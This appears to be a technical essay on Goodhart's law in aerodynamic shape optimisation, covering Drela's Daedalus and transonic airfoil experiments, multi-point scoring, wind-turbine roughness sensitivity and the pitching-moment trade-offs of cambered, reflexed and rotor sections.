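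Even Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system that recommends online content, only partly fits this assumption. The system's true value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The best choice is 5 of each, for a sum of 20. Optimising only two of them gives 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a sum of 14.1. The sum doesn't fall further because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

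Engineers need only enough of some properties, such as depth for the spar. An optimiser can remove surplus depth without doing any harm until the spar no longer fits, and then the harm begins abruptly.

The second theorem applies only if the lower bound is low enough for disaster. It was low enough in Drela's first attempt at the *Daedalus* section, because nothing limited the thickness. The later version set a minimum thickness at the main spar, so the theorem predicts at worst a section of exactly that thickness there, which the builder had already accepted. The losses are also smaller than the mathematics allows if somebody inspects the design before building it, because an unusable drawing wastes only the time spent on it.

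Complete optimisation is realistic when the simulation is fast, as it was for the *Daedalus* problem. It is less realistic when each detailed simulation is slow and only a few dozen can be run, as in *WingBench*. This limit happens to give the unscored requirements some protection. Evolutionary methods and language-model agents jump between designs instead of following a continuous path, but this hardly matters, because the harmful part of the result depends only on where the search ends.

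The score almost always covers fewer attributes than the designer cares about, so this assumption of the theorem usually holds. The theorem is therefore most useful as a warning about fast searches with wide bounds, where the omitted requirement does compete with the score.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The popular wording is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Keith Hoskin reformulated the law along these lines in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the wording in 1997.

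Most airfoils in a published catalogue can be built, so a designer who picks the one with the highest lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) will probably get a section that a workshop can make. This pattern in past data exists largely because people filtered out shapes that couldn't be built before they published. An optimiser that generates its own shapes has no such filter.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms.

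| Variant | Mechanism | Engineering example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest measurement also favours lucky errors | The best of 50 propellers on a noisy test rig is usually a little worse than its reading |
| Extremal | Optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship fails | A tube keeps enough strength as its wall gets thinner, until the wall buckles |
| Causal | Acting on the system changes the relationship | Wind turbines placed where the wind was strongest slow the wind there |
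| Adversarial | Somebody with other goals exploits the measure | A supplier whose panels are checked at ten marked points makes them thick only at those points |

They gave the wind turbine example, and the others are illustrations. They also divide the extremal variant into two cases. In a change of regime, such as buckling, a different relationship takes over beyond some point. In model insufficiency, the relationship was always an approximation, and the terms it neglects are small for ordinary designs but large for optimised ones. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes model insufficiency as a model that "omits factors which dominate the system's behavior after optimization".

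Model insufficiency is the closest match for an omitted requirement. In the square-root example, $V=U+1$ holds exactly while $z$ stays at 1. Once $z$ changes, the neglected $\sqrt z$ accounts for the whole reversal. The example involves no noise and nobody exploiting the score.

Omission can also take other forms. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a goal with several causes, only some of which the measure reflects. If the omitted cause varies like random error, the effect is regressional, and the winning design is only less good than its score suggests. If the cause varies in some other way, the effect is model insufficiency, and if it has a threshold, such as the depth at which a spar stops fitting, the effect is a change of regime. The causal variant applies to the catalogue of airfoils, because the optimiser replaces the process that had kept efficient sections buildable. The adversarial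 variant requires a second party with its own goals, and an ordinary optimiser is not such a party.

### Should designers limit optimisation itself?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for a principled limit on how hard anyone optimises general-purpose AI systems. Much of the reasoning would apply to any optimiser. No written objective fully captures what its author wants, and under strong enough optimisation, some of the gaps mean that improving the objective further makes the real outcome worse. Nobody can tell in advance where that happens, because that would require the complete description of the goal that is missing. The safe course is therefore to stop early, with a margin, or to restrict the system's capacity.

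The claim about gaps is based on a statistical model. Let $G$ be the goal, $M$ the measure and $\xi=M-G$ the discrepancy. Stronger optimisation means raising a threshold $m$ and keeping only candidates with $M$ above it. The effect on $G$ depends largely on the tails of the distributions of $G$ and $\xi$, that is, on how quickly extreme values become rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), found only a weak effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, $M$ and $G$ become negatively correlated among the top candidates.

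Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the goal and the discrepancy depend on each other. If both are normal with mean zero, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and $a>b$, then for large $m$

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With $a=4$, $b=1$ and $c=0$, each extra point of the measure brings 0.8 points of the goal. The measure becomes useless for ranking the very best candidates, but the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. In their second case, large discrepancies have a thick tail and tend to accompany small values of the goal, and the expected goal falls toward zero, its minimum. The expected goal falls faster when the tail is thinner, so tail thickness alone does not determine how bad the result is.

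Maier and colleagues regard the harmful case as a plausible default, because the discrepancy can grow along every dimension that the proxy leaves free. Their judgement concerns general-purpose AI and applies only partly to engineering. The tail results describe what happens as $m$ grows without limit, whereas a wing section has a finite range of shapes and a highest achievable L/D. In the square-root example the discrepancy is $-\sqrt z$, which is never positive, so the score cannot exceed the value by an arbitrarily large amount.

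The turning point does leave some trace. In that example, the gain in $U$ per unit of movement drops from 0.71 to 0.41 when the material runs out. An engineer who noticed this would know that further gains were coming at the expense of something else, but not whether it mattered, because the drop would look the same if the third part were worthless.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the proposal partial theoretical support in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, where they prove what they call Goldilocks' law. Even if the designer can convey very little about the goal, optimising some proxy to some moderate strength does better than the starting point, as long as the behaviours that look equally good at the start are not all equally good in fact. The theorem gives no way to find that strength. Stopping early can also lose a lot of reward. In the experiments of Karwowski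 and colleagues, a rule that used a known bound on the angle between the rewards prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

In engineering, the argument is strongest for requirements that nobody has thought of or knows how to compute. A designer can calculate a known, computable quantity, such as the pitching moment, for each new design, find its turning point, and then add it to the problem. Marklund and colleagues similarly say that designers can usually patch an objective once they have identified a failure, but that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. Limiting optimisation also does little when the coupling is harmful from the first step, because stopping early then only reduces the loss.

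### When omission is harmless

An omitted quantity is safe if it improves along with the score. For a beam of fixed mass, for example, reducing the sag under a load usually also raises the lowest frequency at which the beam vibrates, because both depend on stiffness. A designer who wants a high frequency can therefore often leave it out of the score. But the inner product of the gradients of the score and the omitted quantity has to stay positive throughout the search, including after the design reaches its constraints, and a check at the starting design covers only the first steps.

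Constraints can also protect a quantity left out of the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay exactly at their starting values, and the score matches the designer's valuation of the remaining attributes, every gain in the score is an equal gain in true value. An ordinary constraint is looser, because it lets the quantity get worse until it reaches the limit. If raising the score makes the quantity worse, the designer should expect the result to sit on the limit, and so should set a limit that would be acceptable in the finished product. A constraint on one quantity can also indirectly protect another. For example, a minimum depth for the spars preserves some of the room for fuel, even if nobody wrote a requirement for fuel.

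Finally, the design may have too little freedom for the omitted quantity to change much. The small-drone search in *Engineering.ai* considered only standard wing sections within a narrow range of thickness, so it could not have produced a section with no room for a spar. If $q$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of movement in the design variables, and the design can move at most a distance $d$ from its starting point, then

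$$|\Delta q|\le K d$$

If $Kd$ is smaller than the margin by which the starting design meets the requirement, no optimiser can violate the requirement. The same kind of bound applies to the score, so narrow ranges also limit how much the search can improve the design.

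## Drela's airfoil experiments: more design freedom, worse wings

If narrow ranges limit both the gain and the loss, giving an optimiser more freedom should increase both. Engineers in the 1970s could handle only a few design variables, but by the 1990s faster ways of computing gradients let a modest workstation handle hundreds, and truly optimal wings seemed within reach. In 1998, Drela optimised two wing sections repeatedly with more and more variables. Drag at the scored condition fell as the number of variables grew, but the wings became less useful.

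### Setting up the problem

The first starting point was the DAE-11, the section that Drela had designed by hand for *Daedalus* in 1987. The optimiser could move each surface in or out by a sum of waves:

$$\Delta n(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\,\frac{1}{k}\sin\!\left(\frac{k\pi s}{s_{\text{side}}}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the distance along the upper or lower surface, $s_{\text{side}}$ is that surface's full length, and $\Delta n$ is how far the surface moves at that point. The design variables are the amplitudes $G_k$. Low-$k$ waves change the whole surface gently and high-$k$ waves add fine ripples, so more variables allowed finer detail.

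A human-powered aircraft needs the least possible drag at its design lift, so Drela first minimised the drag coefficient at a lift coefficient of 1.25. With 40 variables and no other constraints, the optimiser produced the impossibly thin section described earlier. The first visible problem was a trailing edge that turned in on itself. After several attempts, Drela fixed the lift coefficient at 1.25 and held five other quantities at the DAE-11's own values: the pitching moment coefficient (−0.133), the angles of the leading and trailing edges, and the thickness at each of the two spars. Sharpe and Hansman's later version uses nearly the same figures as limits. The pitching moment had to be constrained because the optimiser otherwise made it more negative, which required a heavier wing structure.

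The lift condition fixes the angle of attack. Each of the other five conditions removes one degree of freedom (an independent way for the shape to change), so $K$ waves leave $K-5$ degrees of freedom.

### One operating point

Drela ran the problem with 5, 10, 20 and 40 degrees of freedom. The shape and the drag had both levelled off by 40, which suggests that the optimiser had found the best shape, or at least the best one near the starting airfoil.

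The paper reports a 13% drag reduction, but the coefficients printed with it, 0.0994 before and 0.0836 after, give 16%. These coefficients are also about ten times larger than the values on the accompanying plot, whose axis runs from 0.0080 to 0.0100. A misplaced decimal point would explain the size of the coefficients but not the difference between the percentages, so the 13% is best treated as the paper's own figure.

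Adding degrees of freedom reduced drag at the scored lift coefficient of 1.25, but it narrowed the range of lift over which the new section beat the DAE-11 almost to nothing. The polar developed a sharp point at the scored condition, with drag rising steeply on both sides. An aircraft never holds exactly one lift coefficient, so in practice the sections got considerably worse as the score improved.

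Drela did not find this surprising in retrospect. Airfoil design consists mostly of trade-offs, nearly all of which involve off-design performance. If the objective ignores these trade-offs, only luck would produce a good airfoil, and "the number of poor airfoils vastly exceeds the number of good airfoils".

### The bump and the bubble

The optimiser had raised a small bump on the surface. The bump helped because of its effect on the boundary layer, the thin layer of air that the surface slows by friction. On a slow aircraft, this layer starts out laminar, flowing in smooth sheets, and separates easily from the surface where the pressure rises toward the rear. The separated layer soon turns turbulent, mixes with the air around it and reattaches farther back. The pocket of nearly still air underneath is called a separation bubble, and the mixing needed to close it adds drag.

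The bump fills the separation bubble, rising just far enough to meet the separated layer where that layer turns turbulent. The layer can then reattach without stirring up much still air. At least in the simulation, the resulting drag reduction is a real physical effect.

But the bubble moves when the lift changes, while the bump stays in place. At lower lift, the boundary layer is still laminar when it reaches the bump and separates there, forming a bigger bubble than it would on the smooth section. At higher lift, the transition to turbulence quickly moves ahead of the bump, which raises friction, thickens the layer downstream and soon causes a stall.

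The gain at the scored condition therefore directly caused the loss off-design, and searching harder could not separate the two. Only fine waves can form a bump the size of a bubble, so the problem grew with the number of variables.

### Two and six operating points

Drela next replaced the single drag value with a weighted average over several lift coefficients and kept the same geometric constraints.

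| Lift coefficients scored | Weights | Degrees of freedom before the result levelled off | Bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 1.0, 1.5 | 1/3, 2/3 | 60 | 2 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 5/45, 6/45, 7/45, 8/45, 9/45, 10/45 | 90 | 6 |

The two-point run covered the ends of the expected operating range. The higher lift coefficient mattered more and needed twice the weight, because otherwise too much performance was lost there. The polar had two dips, one at each scored condition, with extra drag between them. In practice, the section was still worse than the DAE-11, though by less than the one-point section.

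The six-point run covered lift coefficients slightly beyond the expected range of 1.0 to 1.5. It produced six bumps, each at the position of the bubble for one scored lift coefficient. Between those lift coefficients, the bubble lay between two bumps and the drag rose again, but much less than before. Over the lower part of the polar, the section seemed slightly better than the DAE-11. Drela thought even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen the six bumps, although they made perfect sense afterwards.

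The surface also had slight irregularities in its curvature over most of its length. These had almost no effect on drag, so the optimisation did not remove them. The bumps, by contrast, appeared because they improved the score.

Even without the bumps, the section would have been hard to build with the methods used for human-powered aircraft. It had a highly curved trailing edge, a hollow in the upper surface about 70% of the way back, and an underside that curved outward in some places and inward in others. Adding a constraint could rule out each of these features, but nobody could have known which constraints to write before seeing the result. Drela concluded that optimisation is still trial and error, but the engineer now adjusts the problem statement instead of the shape.

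### A section for faster flight

The second starting point was the RAE-2822, a well-known test airfoil for flight near the speed of sound. Designs were scored at Mach 0.74, or 74% of the speed of sound. At that speed, air accelerates over the top of the airfoil until it is supersonic, then slows abruptly in a shock wave, which adds drag. Drela fixed the lift coefficient at 0.733, the angles of the leading and trailing edges, and the thickness 35% of the way back. He did not constrain the pitching moment.

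The optimiser cut drag by 40%. It kept the required thickness at the 35% chord point but thinned the section around it. This considerably reduced the average depth available for the spar box, the wide hollow beam that carries the load in a jet transport's wing, so thickness at one point was a poor proxy for strength.

Drela replaced it with a limit on how much the skin of the box stretches when the wing bends. At a point on the skin at height $y$, the strain per unit of bending moment, for a material of unit stiffness, is

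$$\epsilon=\frac{y-y_0}{\oint (y-y_0)^2\,t\,ds}$$

where $t$ is the skin thickness and $y_0$ is the height of the line that neither stretches nor shortens. A deeper box has a larger integral and so strains less. Holding the root-mean-square strain at its chosen value therefore preserves roughly the average depth of the box, wherever the optimiser puts it.

With this constraint and 40 degrees of freedom, the drag coefficient fell from 0.0178 to 0.0112, a reduction of 37%. This was only three percentage points less than without the constraint, so most of the original saving had apparently not depended on thinning the box. The box kept a reasonable depth, but the underside now had a deep hollow in front of it and a smaller one behind. The front hollow, which no constraint covered, added useful lift but might be impractical to build.

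The 37% drag reduction was also partly misleading, because it depended on flying at Mach 0.74. At that speed, a slight bump halfway along the upper surface let the supersonic air slow down gradually, which removed the shock. The surface ahead of the bump was flatter than on the original section. At lower speeds, the air accelerated strongly over this flatter part and formed a strong shock, so drag was considerably higher than on the original. Above Mach 0.74, the air accelerated past the bump and formed a strong shock behind it.

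When Drela scored two speeds, Mach 0.68 with a weight of 1/3 and Mach 0.74 with a weight of 2/3, the resulting airfoil had two bumps and was no better above Mach 0.74. Drela then scored four speeds, Mach 0.68, 0.71, 0.74 and 0.76, with weights of 1/7, 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7. The resulting airfoil looked like an attractive improvement on the original and could fly noticeably faster before its drag began to climb steeply. It still had bumps, but they were much milder than those on the *Daedalus* airfoil.

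Three faults remained: the hollow in the front underside, a rather thin trailing edge, and a more negative pitching moment. Adding more speeds to the score had improved only the drag. In the *Daedalus* runs, a constraint had kept the moment at −0.133.

### How many operating points are enough

The bumps would blend into a smooth surface if the scored operating points were close enough together. Drela therefore proposed increasing the number of operating points in proportion to the number of design variables. More variables let the optimiser make finer changes to the shape, so more operating points are needed to prevent changes that help at only one of them.

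This takes a lot of computation, because the work per step rises in proportion to the number of operating points, and the number of steps was typically several times the number of variables. If the number of operating points grows in proportion to the number of variables, doubling both roughly quadruples the work. An engineer can instead use fewer variables or limit the surface's curvature, but may then miss a much better design, and there is no clear way to tell how many variables are enough.

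Li, Huyse and Padula (2001), in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, turned the proposal into a theorem. Suppose a section has $m$ free variables, collected in a list $D$, and the objective adds the drag $f(D,M_i)$ at $r$ Mach numbers with fixed positive weights $w_i$. At the best-scoring design, the weighted gradients cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} w_i\,\nabla f(D,M_i)=0$$

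Each gradient is therefore a combination of the others, so together they span at most $r-1$ dimensions. If $r$ is no larger than $m$, some direction of change is at right angles to all of them. A small step of size $t$ in that direction changes drag at the scored speeds only in proportion to $t^2$. At an unscored speed, drag generally changes in proportion to $t$, and the engineer can choose the sign that lowers it. With a step of 0.01, the reduction in drag at the unscored speed is of order 0.01, while any increase at the scored speeds is of order 0.0001.

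The optimiser has thus missed an improvement elsewhere that would have carried almost no penalty. Avoiding this requires at least $m+1$ operating points for $m$ design variables, so the 90-variable *Daedalus* section would need 91 instead of six.

The theorem does not imply that the optimised section is worse than the starting section. In a test with 20 variables and four scored speeds between Mach 0.7 and 0.8, Li and colleagues found dips in drag at the scored speeds, but drag was still at least 46% lower than the starting section's at all 24 speeds they checked, and 81% lower overall. Their own method, which adjusts the weights at every step to reduce drag evenly, removed the dips but reduced drag by only 70% overall and by 1.4% at the least improved speed.

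The different starting points probably explain much of the contrast with Drela's result. The DAE-11 was already a careful design for its job, so it had a lot of performance to lose. Li and colleagues started from a plain symmetric section poorly suited to the task, which left room for large improvements at every speed. Their simulation also ignored friction, so it had no separation bubbles for the optimiser to fill.

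The drag curve had no dips after 25 steps, but it had all four when the run ended seven or eight steps later. Stopping early would have avoided them here, as the argument for limited optimisation predicts, but only someone who plotted drag at the unscored speeds would have known when to stop.

### Where optimisation helps

The paper lists eight drawbacks and four advantages. Most of the drawbacks follow directly from the experiments. Two others are that the finished shapes usually need smoothing and that nobody can tell beforehand which operating points to use, although sampling slightly beyond the expected range seemed to work best.

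Drela also found that an optimiser quickly suggests directions for improvement once a designer's intuition has run out. It can handle unusual requirements from outside aerodynamics if they are stated precisely, as with the strain formula for the spar box. It suits problems that inherently involve several operating points, and problems in which outside constraints leave little freedom. For a problem with a single operating point, it is often better to use the older inverse method, in which the designer specifies the pressure along the surface and a program works out the shape.

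These experiments are good evidence for a mechanism. Drela changed the number of variables and the number of operating points separately, the bumps appeared where the theory of separation bubbles predicts, and the same pattern appeared in a very different kind of flow. But the optimised sections existed only in simulation, and two sections chosen to explore the problem cannot show how often it occurs in practice. Engineers who plot the whole polar before accepting a design would reject most of these sections at once. Estimating the frequency would require records from many ordinary design projects, including the successful ones.

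### The same wing with fewer variables

Sharpe and Hansman tested their program, NeuralFoil, on the six-point *Daedalus* problem because the problem had a known good answer. They were looking for a different fault, an optimiser exploiting errors in the program. Unlike Drela, they let the flight speed fall as the lift coefficient rose, as it must for an aircraft of constant weight in level flight.

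They solved the problem once with NeuralFoil and once with XFoil, an older program that calculates the flow from physical equations. They then analysed both results and the DAE-11 in XFoil and found little difference between the three. Fazliani and colleagues later checked the sections from their four successful optimisers in the same way, and NeuralFoil's drag values were within 0.5% of XFoil's.

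Neither team reported a row of six bumps, most likely because the optimiser had 18 shape variables rather than 90. Each surface was a blend of eight broad, smooth curves, plus adjustments to the nose and the trailing edge, which is probably too coarse to form a bump the size of a bubble. Six operating points is still fewer than the theorem requires for 18 variables, even allowing for the freedom that the constraints remove. Using too few operating points therefore doesn't always do visible harm, and the size of the details the variables can produce seems to matter as much as the number of variables.

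Reducing the number of variables did not help with requirements that the problem left out. For example, eight smooth curves can easily form the broad hollow under the plastic film. Sharpe and Hansman attribute the remaining differences from the hand-designed airfoil to such omitted requirements, and they recommend the optimised airfoil as a starting point for an expert.

### Dirty wind-turbine blades

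An operating condition can also include the state of the surface. Over 15 to 25 years, wind-turbine blades collect dirt and insects and wear away at the front, and a section that works well when clean may lose much of its lift. In *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Wind Turbine Airfoils Incorporating Leading-Edge Roughness Insensitivity* (2026), Cameron and Lackner ran an evolutionary search for sections 21% thick, with the angle of attack fixed at 7°. One version scored clean lift and L/D, and the other also scored the share of lift lost when the surface is rough. They simulated roughness by making the boundary layer turn turbulent much nearer the front.

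The results form a Pareto front rather than the optimum of a weighted score, so they include the extremes. The table compares three sections from the second version with the DU 93-210, an established turbine section.

| Section | Clean lift coefficient | Clean L/D | Lift lost when rough | Camber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DU 93-210 | 1.27 | 138 | 13% | 2.8% |
| Highest lift | 2.38 | 61 | 41% | 18.3% |
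| Highest L/D | 1.76 | 173 | 26% | 7.6% |
| Highest lift with camber of at most 5% | 1.70 | 147 | 8% | 4.7% |

The highest-lift section has 87% more lift than the DU 93-210 when both are clean. After roughness losses, their lift coefficients are about 1.42 and 1.11, so the advantage shrinks to 28%. When the search did not score roughness, its highest-lift section was very similar, with a lift coefficient of 2.41 and 17% camber. Cameron and Lackner did not report that section's roughness loss, but it would probably be just as large.

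The optimised sections that carried more of their lift toward the rear were more sensitive to roughness. The long-standing rule is that such sections are less sensitive, because dirt collects at the front. With a rough surface, the boundary layer is turbulent along nearly the whole chord and grows thick. On a highly cambered section, it then meets a steep rise in pressure toward the rear and separates. On the highest-lift section, roughness moved separation forward from about 85% of the chord to about 40%, which destroyed the lift at the rear.

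The rule came from sections with less than 3% camber, on which even a thickened boundary layer stays attached over most of the chord. The optimiser had moved to cambers between 5% and 18%, where the flow pattern is different. This is a regime change, one form of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

The boundary between the two regimes is uncertain. As Cameron and Lackner restricted their analysis to sections with less and less camber, the harm from rearward lift shrank to nearly zero at 2% camber, but rearward lift never became beneficial. They attribute the lack of a benefit partly to simulating very severe roughness. They also used only XFoil, and their flow conditions match smaller blades better than those of large offshore turbines.

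The last section in the table beats the DU 93-210 on all three scored quantities, so high lift did not have to come with high sensitivity to dirt. But it is much thinner toward the rear. Four fifths of the way back, its thickness is 3.1% of the chord, compared with 5.8% for the DU 93-210. The search set a minimum thickness there but gave no credit for exceeding it, and in the version without roughness, nearly every section sampled from the Pareto front was at the minimum.

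## Pitching moment and manufacturability: one easy to compute, one hard to define

Many of the searches described so far scored neither the pitching moment nor ease of manufacture. Adding the moment would have taken almost no effort. XFoil prints the moment coefficient in the same table as lift and drag, and a script in Tsai's (2015) *Shape Optimization of Cambered Airfoils Using a Genetic Algorithm* reads all three in a single line. An engineer who leaves the moment out of a score does so either by choice or by oversight. However, no program returns a number for manufacturability that engineers generally accept.

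An example optimiser in AeroSandbox, an open-source library for aircraft design, limits the pitching moment coefficient directly, to no lower than −0.08. For manufacturability, it uses four constraints on the shape: a trailing edge 0.15% of the chord thick, a trailing-edge angle of at least 5°, and a thickness of at least 12% of the chord at one point and 1.5% at another. An aerofoil could satisfy all four and still have a surface that nobody can build.

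### Why camber brings a nose-down moment

Thin-airfoil theory replaces a section with its mean camber line and ignores thickness and friction. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Fluids* works through the simplest curved case, a parabola. If the greatest height of the camber line is a fraction $h$ of the chord $c$, its height at a distance $x$ from the leading edge is

$$Z(x)=4hx\left(1-\frac{x}{c}\right)$$

Substituting $x=\tfrac{c}{2}(1-\cos\theta)$ turns the slope of the line into a single cosine:

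$$\frac{dZ}{dx}=4h\left(1-\frac{2x}{c}\right)=4h\cos\theta$$

The theory describes the flow with a series of coefficients. With the angle of attack $\alpha$ in radians, they are

$$A_0=\alpha-\frac1\pi\int_0^\pi\frac{dZ}{dx}\,d\theta,\qquad A_n=\frac2\pi\int_0^\pi\frac{dZ}{dx}\cos n\theta\,d\theta$$

For the parabola, $A_0=\alpha$, $A_1=4h$ and the rest are zero. The lift coefficient and the moment coefficient about the quarter-chord point follow:

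$$C_L=\pi(2A_0+A_1)=2\pi\alpha+4\pi h,\qquad C_m=\frac{\pi}{4}(A_2-A_1)=-\pi h$$

At zero angle of attack, a camber of $h$ gives a lift coefficient of $4\pi h$ and a moment coefficient of $-\pi h$, so the moment coefficient due to camber is minus one quarter of the lift coefficient due to camber. A camber of 4% gives a lift coefficient of 0.50 and a moment coefficient of −0.126.

The factor of one quarter comes from where the lift acts. Lift from the angle of attack is concentrated near the leading edge and acts at the quarter-chord point, so it produces no moment about that point. Lift from parabolic camber is symmetric about mid-chord, so it acts a quarter of a chord farther back. The ratio is also close to the theoretical value for the NACA 9512, a real section of this kind that language-model agents designed in Kumar and Karniadakis's *Toward Autonomous Engineering Design*.

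### What the moment costs an aircraft with a tail

Suppose a wing has a lift coefficient of 1.135 and a moment coefficient of −0.272. The aircraft's centre of gravity is at the quarter-chord point, and its tail is three chords behind that. To stop the nose from dropping, the tail must push down. If $\Delta C_L$ is the tail's download on the same scale as the wing's lift coefficient, the two moments balance when

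$$3\,\Delta C_L=0.272,\qquad \Delta C_L\approx 0.09$$

This is 8% of the wing's lift, so only the remaining 92% supports the aircraft. The true lift-to-drag ratio is therefore at least 8% below the wing's, before adding the drag of the tail. A program that analyses the section alone calculates neither the lost lift nor the tail's drag.

Placing the tail twice as far back halves the download it needs. Moving the centre of gravity back to 35% of the chord also reduces the download, to about 5% of the lift, because the wing's lift then pushes the nose up. But this makes the aircraft less stable, which limits how much a designer can gain this way. In fast flight the download is a larger share of the lift, because the wing flies at a smaller angle of attack and a lower lift coefficient, while in theory its moment coefficient stays the same. At a lift coefficient of 0.4, the same download is 23%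 of the lift.

The moment also twists the wing. The twisting load on each slice is proportional to the moment coefficient, the square of the airspeed and the square of the chord, so doubling the speed quadruples the load. A nose-down twist reduces the angle of attack toward the tip and changes the lift distribution along the wing. A stiffer skin and spar can resist the twist, but they add weight. This is why Drela fixed the moment coefficient in the *Daedalus* runs.

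### Rotor blades

Helicopter blades are long, slender and easy to twist, so they tolerate much less pitching moment than wings. The vast majority of rotor blades use sections with a moment coefficient between −0.02 and +0.02, according to the Sikorsky patent *Rotor Blade Assembly with High Pitching Moment Airfoil Section* (Moffitt, Duh and Berezin, 2009). The wing in the example above exceeds that limit more than tenfold. Propeller blades are stiff enough to use sections with strong moments.

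The speed of the air over a rotor blade also changes during each turn. If the tip moves at 220 metres per second and the helicopter flies at 70, the air meets the tip at 290 metres per second on one side of the aircraft and at 150 on the other. The twisting load then varies by a factor of 3.7 in every revolution. This variation shakes the aircraft and wears out the rods and joints that control the blades.

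The patent describes a section called SC-X, which engineers had numerically optimised for high maximum lift and for low drag near the speed of sound. Its moment coefficient is more negative than −0.035. Moffitt and colleagues simulated it on a Black Hawk helicopter blade. Using SC-X along the whole blade significantly reduced the power needed but raised the oscillating twisting load by 68%, which they considered unacceptable. Using it only on the outer fifth of the blade kept most of the power saving and removed much of the extra load. Adding a tapered tip and a counterweight brought the load close to that of a conventional blade.

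In this way, the engineers reduced the harm without changing the section. A search that varies only the section cannot find such a remedy, and a strict limit on the section's pitching moment would have ruled out SC-X.

### Getting lift with less moment

A tailless aircraft with an unswept wing has to balance within the length of the chord. A downward force at the trailing edge acts only three quarters of a chord behind the quarter-chord point, so cancelling a moment coefficient of −0.272 from there would take a force coefficient of 0.36, about a third of the wing's lift in the example. For stability, the centre of gravity must also lie ahead of the quarter-chord point, so the section needs a slightly positive moment. With the centre of gravity 5% of the chord ahead of that point and a lift coefficient of 0.5, the required moment coefficient is +0.025.

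Designers of such aircraft often use reflex, an upward curve of the camber line near the trailing edge. In thin-airfoil theory, lift depends on $A_0$ and $A_1$, while the moment depends on $A_1$ and $A_2$. Adding $4h(\cos 2\theta+\tfrac13)$ to the slope of the parabola makes $A_2$ equal to $A_1$, so the moment disappears. (The $\tfrac13$ keeps both ends of the line on the chord.) The lift at zero angle of attack falls to a third, but increasing the angle of attack by $4h/3$ radians, or about 3° for $h=0.04$, restores it.

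In the theory, a section can produce lift with no pitching moment. In real air, the penalty for this depends on whether the flow stays attached, because the front of the section has to carry nearly all the lift.

Tsai's experiments quantified that trade-off. Tsai used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the highest maximum lift coefficient in sections 18% thick, at a flow condition typical of light aircraft. Tsai ran the search nine times, each with a different fixed pitching moment, and used XFoil to predict the lift.

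| Design moment coefficient | Maximum lift coefficient | Type of section |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.105 | Reflexed |
| −0.025 | 2.115 | Reflexed |
| −0.050 | 2.133 | Reflexed |
| −0.075 | 2.045 | Loaded toward the rear |
| −0.100 | 2.126 | Loaded toward the rear |
| −0.125 | 2.173 | Loaded toward the rear |
| −0.150 | 2.250 | Loaded toward the rear |
| −0.175 | 2.259 | Loaded toward the rear |
| −0.200 | 2.262 | Loaded toward the rear |

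Removing the pitching moment of −0.200 reduced the maximum lift by only 7%. If every section had kept a parabolic camber line and the same angle of attack, maximum lift would have fallen by 0.8 instead of 0.16. The search avoided most of this loss by changing the kind of section. For weak moments, it put a lot of camber near the nose, where camber has little effect on the moment, and added a slight reflex at the back. For stronger moments, it moved the camber to the rear.

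Maximum lift drops by 4% where the type of section changes. Tsai ran each case once, so the search may have missed a better section at −0.075. Either way, a designer who may use any moment down to −0.075 should choose the reflexed section at −0.050, which has more lift and a smaller moment. Fixing the moment at exactly −0.075 would exclude that section.

In another run, Tsai fixed the moment coefficient at −0.060 and maximised the lift-to-drag ratio. The best section reached a ratio of 315 at an angle of attack of 10°. The moment constraint did not protect against stall, and the section stalled abruptly just beyond 10.75°, so a pilot flying at the scored condition would have had a margin of less than one degree.

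A tight limit on pitching moment can add more drag on a rotor blade. Dadone (1978), in *Design and Analytical Study of a Rotor Airfoil*, set twelve targets for a new section, and the first was a moment coefficient within 0.01 of zero at zero lift. Meeting it required a shape near the trailing edge that slows the air abruptly, which makes the flow separate early. The new section narrowly met its highest-priority targets, but in hover, separation raised its estimated drag coefficient from 0.0078 to 0.0102, above the target of 0.008. A revised shape delayed the separation and, on a larger blade, lowered the drag coefficient from 0.0094 to 0.0078, but it probably exceeded the moment limit.

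Later optimisers have run into the same limit. In *A Numerical Optimization Framework for Rotor Airfoil Design*, Wilke capped the average size of the moment coefficient at 0.015 or 0.02, depending on the section. Most of the best designs came close to violating a constraint. Wilke concluded that a looser moment limit would allow more lift with less drag but would require stronger rotor materials. Even with the cap, a pair of new sections reduced the calculated power in forward flight by 8.6%.

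Low moment and low drag don't always conflict, though. NACA, NASA's predecessor, ruled out its low-drag 6-series sections for rotors because their moments were too strong. But NASA later reported that two rotor sections, the RC(4)-10 and RC(5)-10, had almost no moment and, at up to 63% of the speed of sound, generally had less drag than an older section. As in the comparison between Drela's results and those of Li and colleagues, much depends on how good the starting section was.

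A moment that is easy to compute can also be inaccurate. Dadone reported differences of up to 0.01 between calculated and measured moment coefficients when there was little separation, and much larger differences when there was a lot. Even an error of 0.01 is as large as the first target, so a section could meet the target in the calculation but miss it in the wind tunnel.

### Turning manufacturability into geometry

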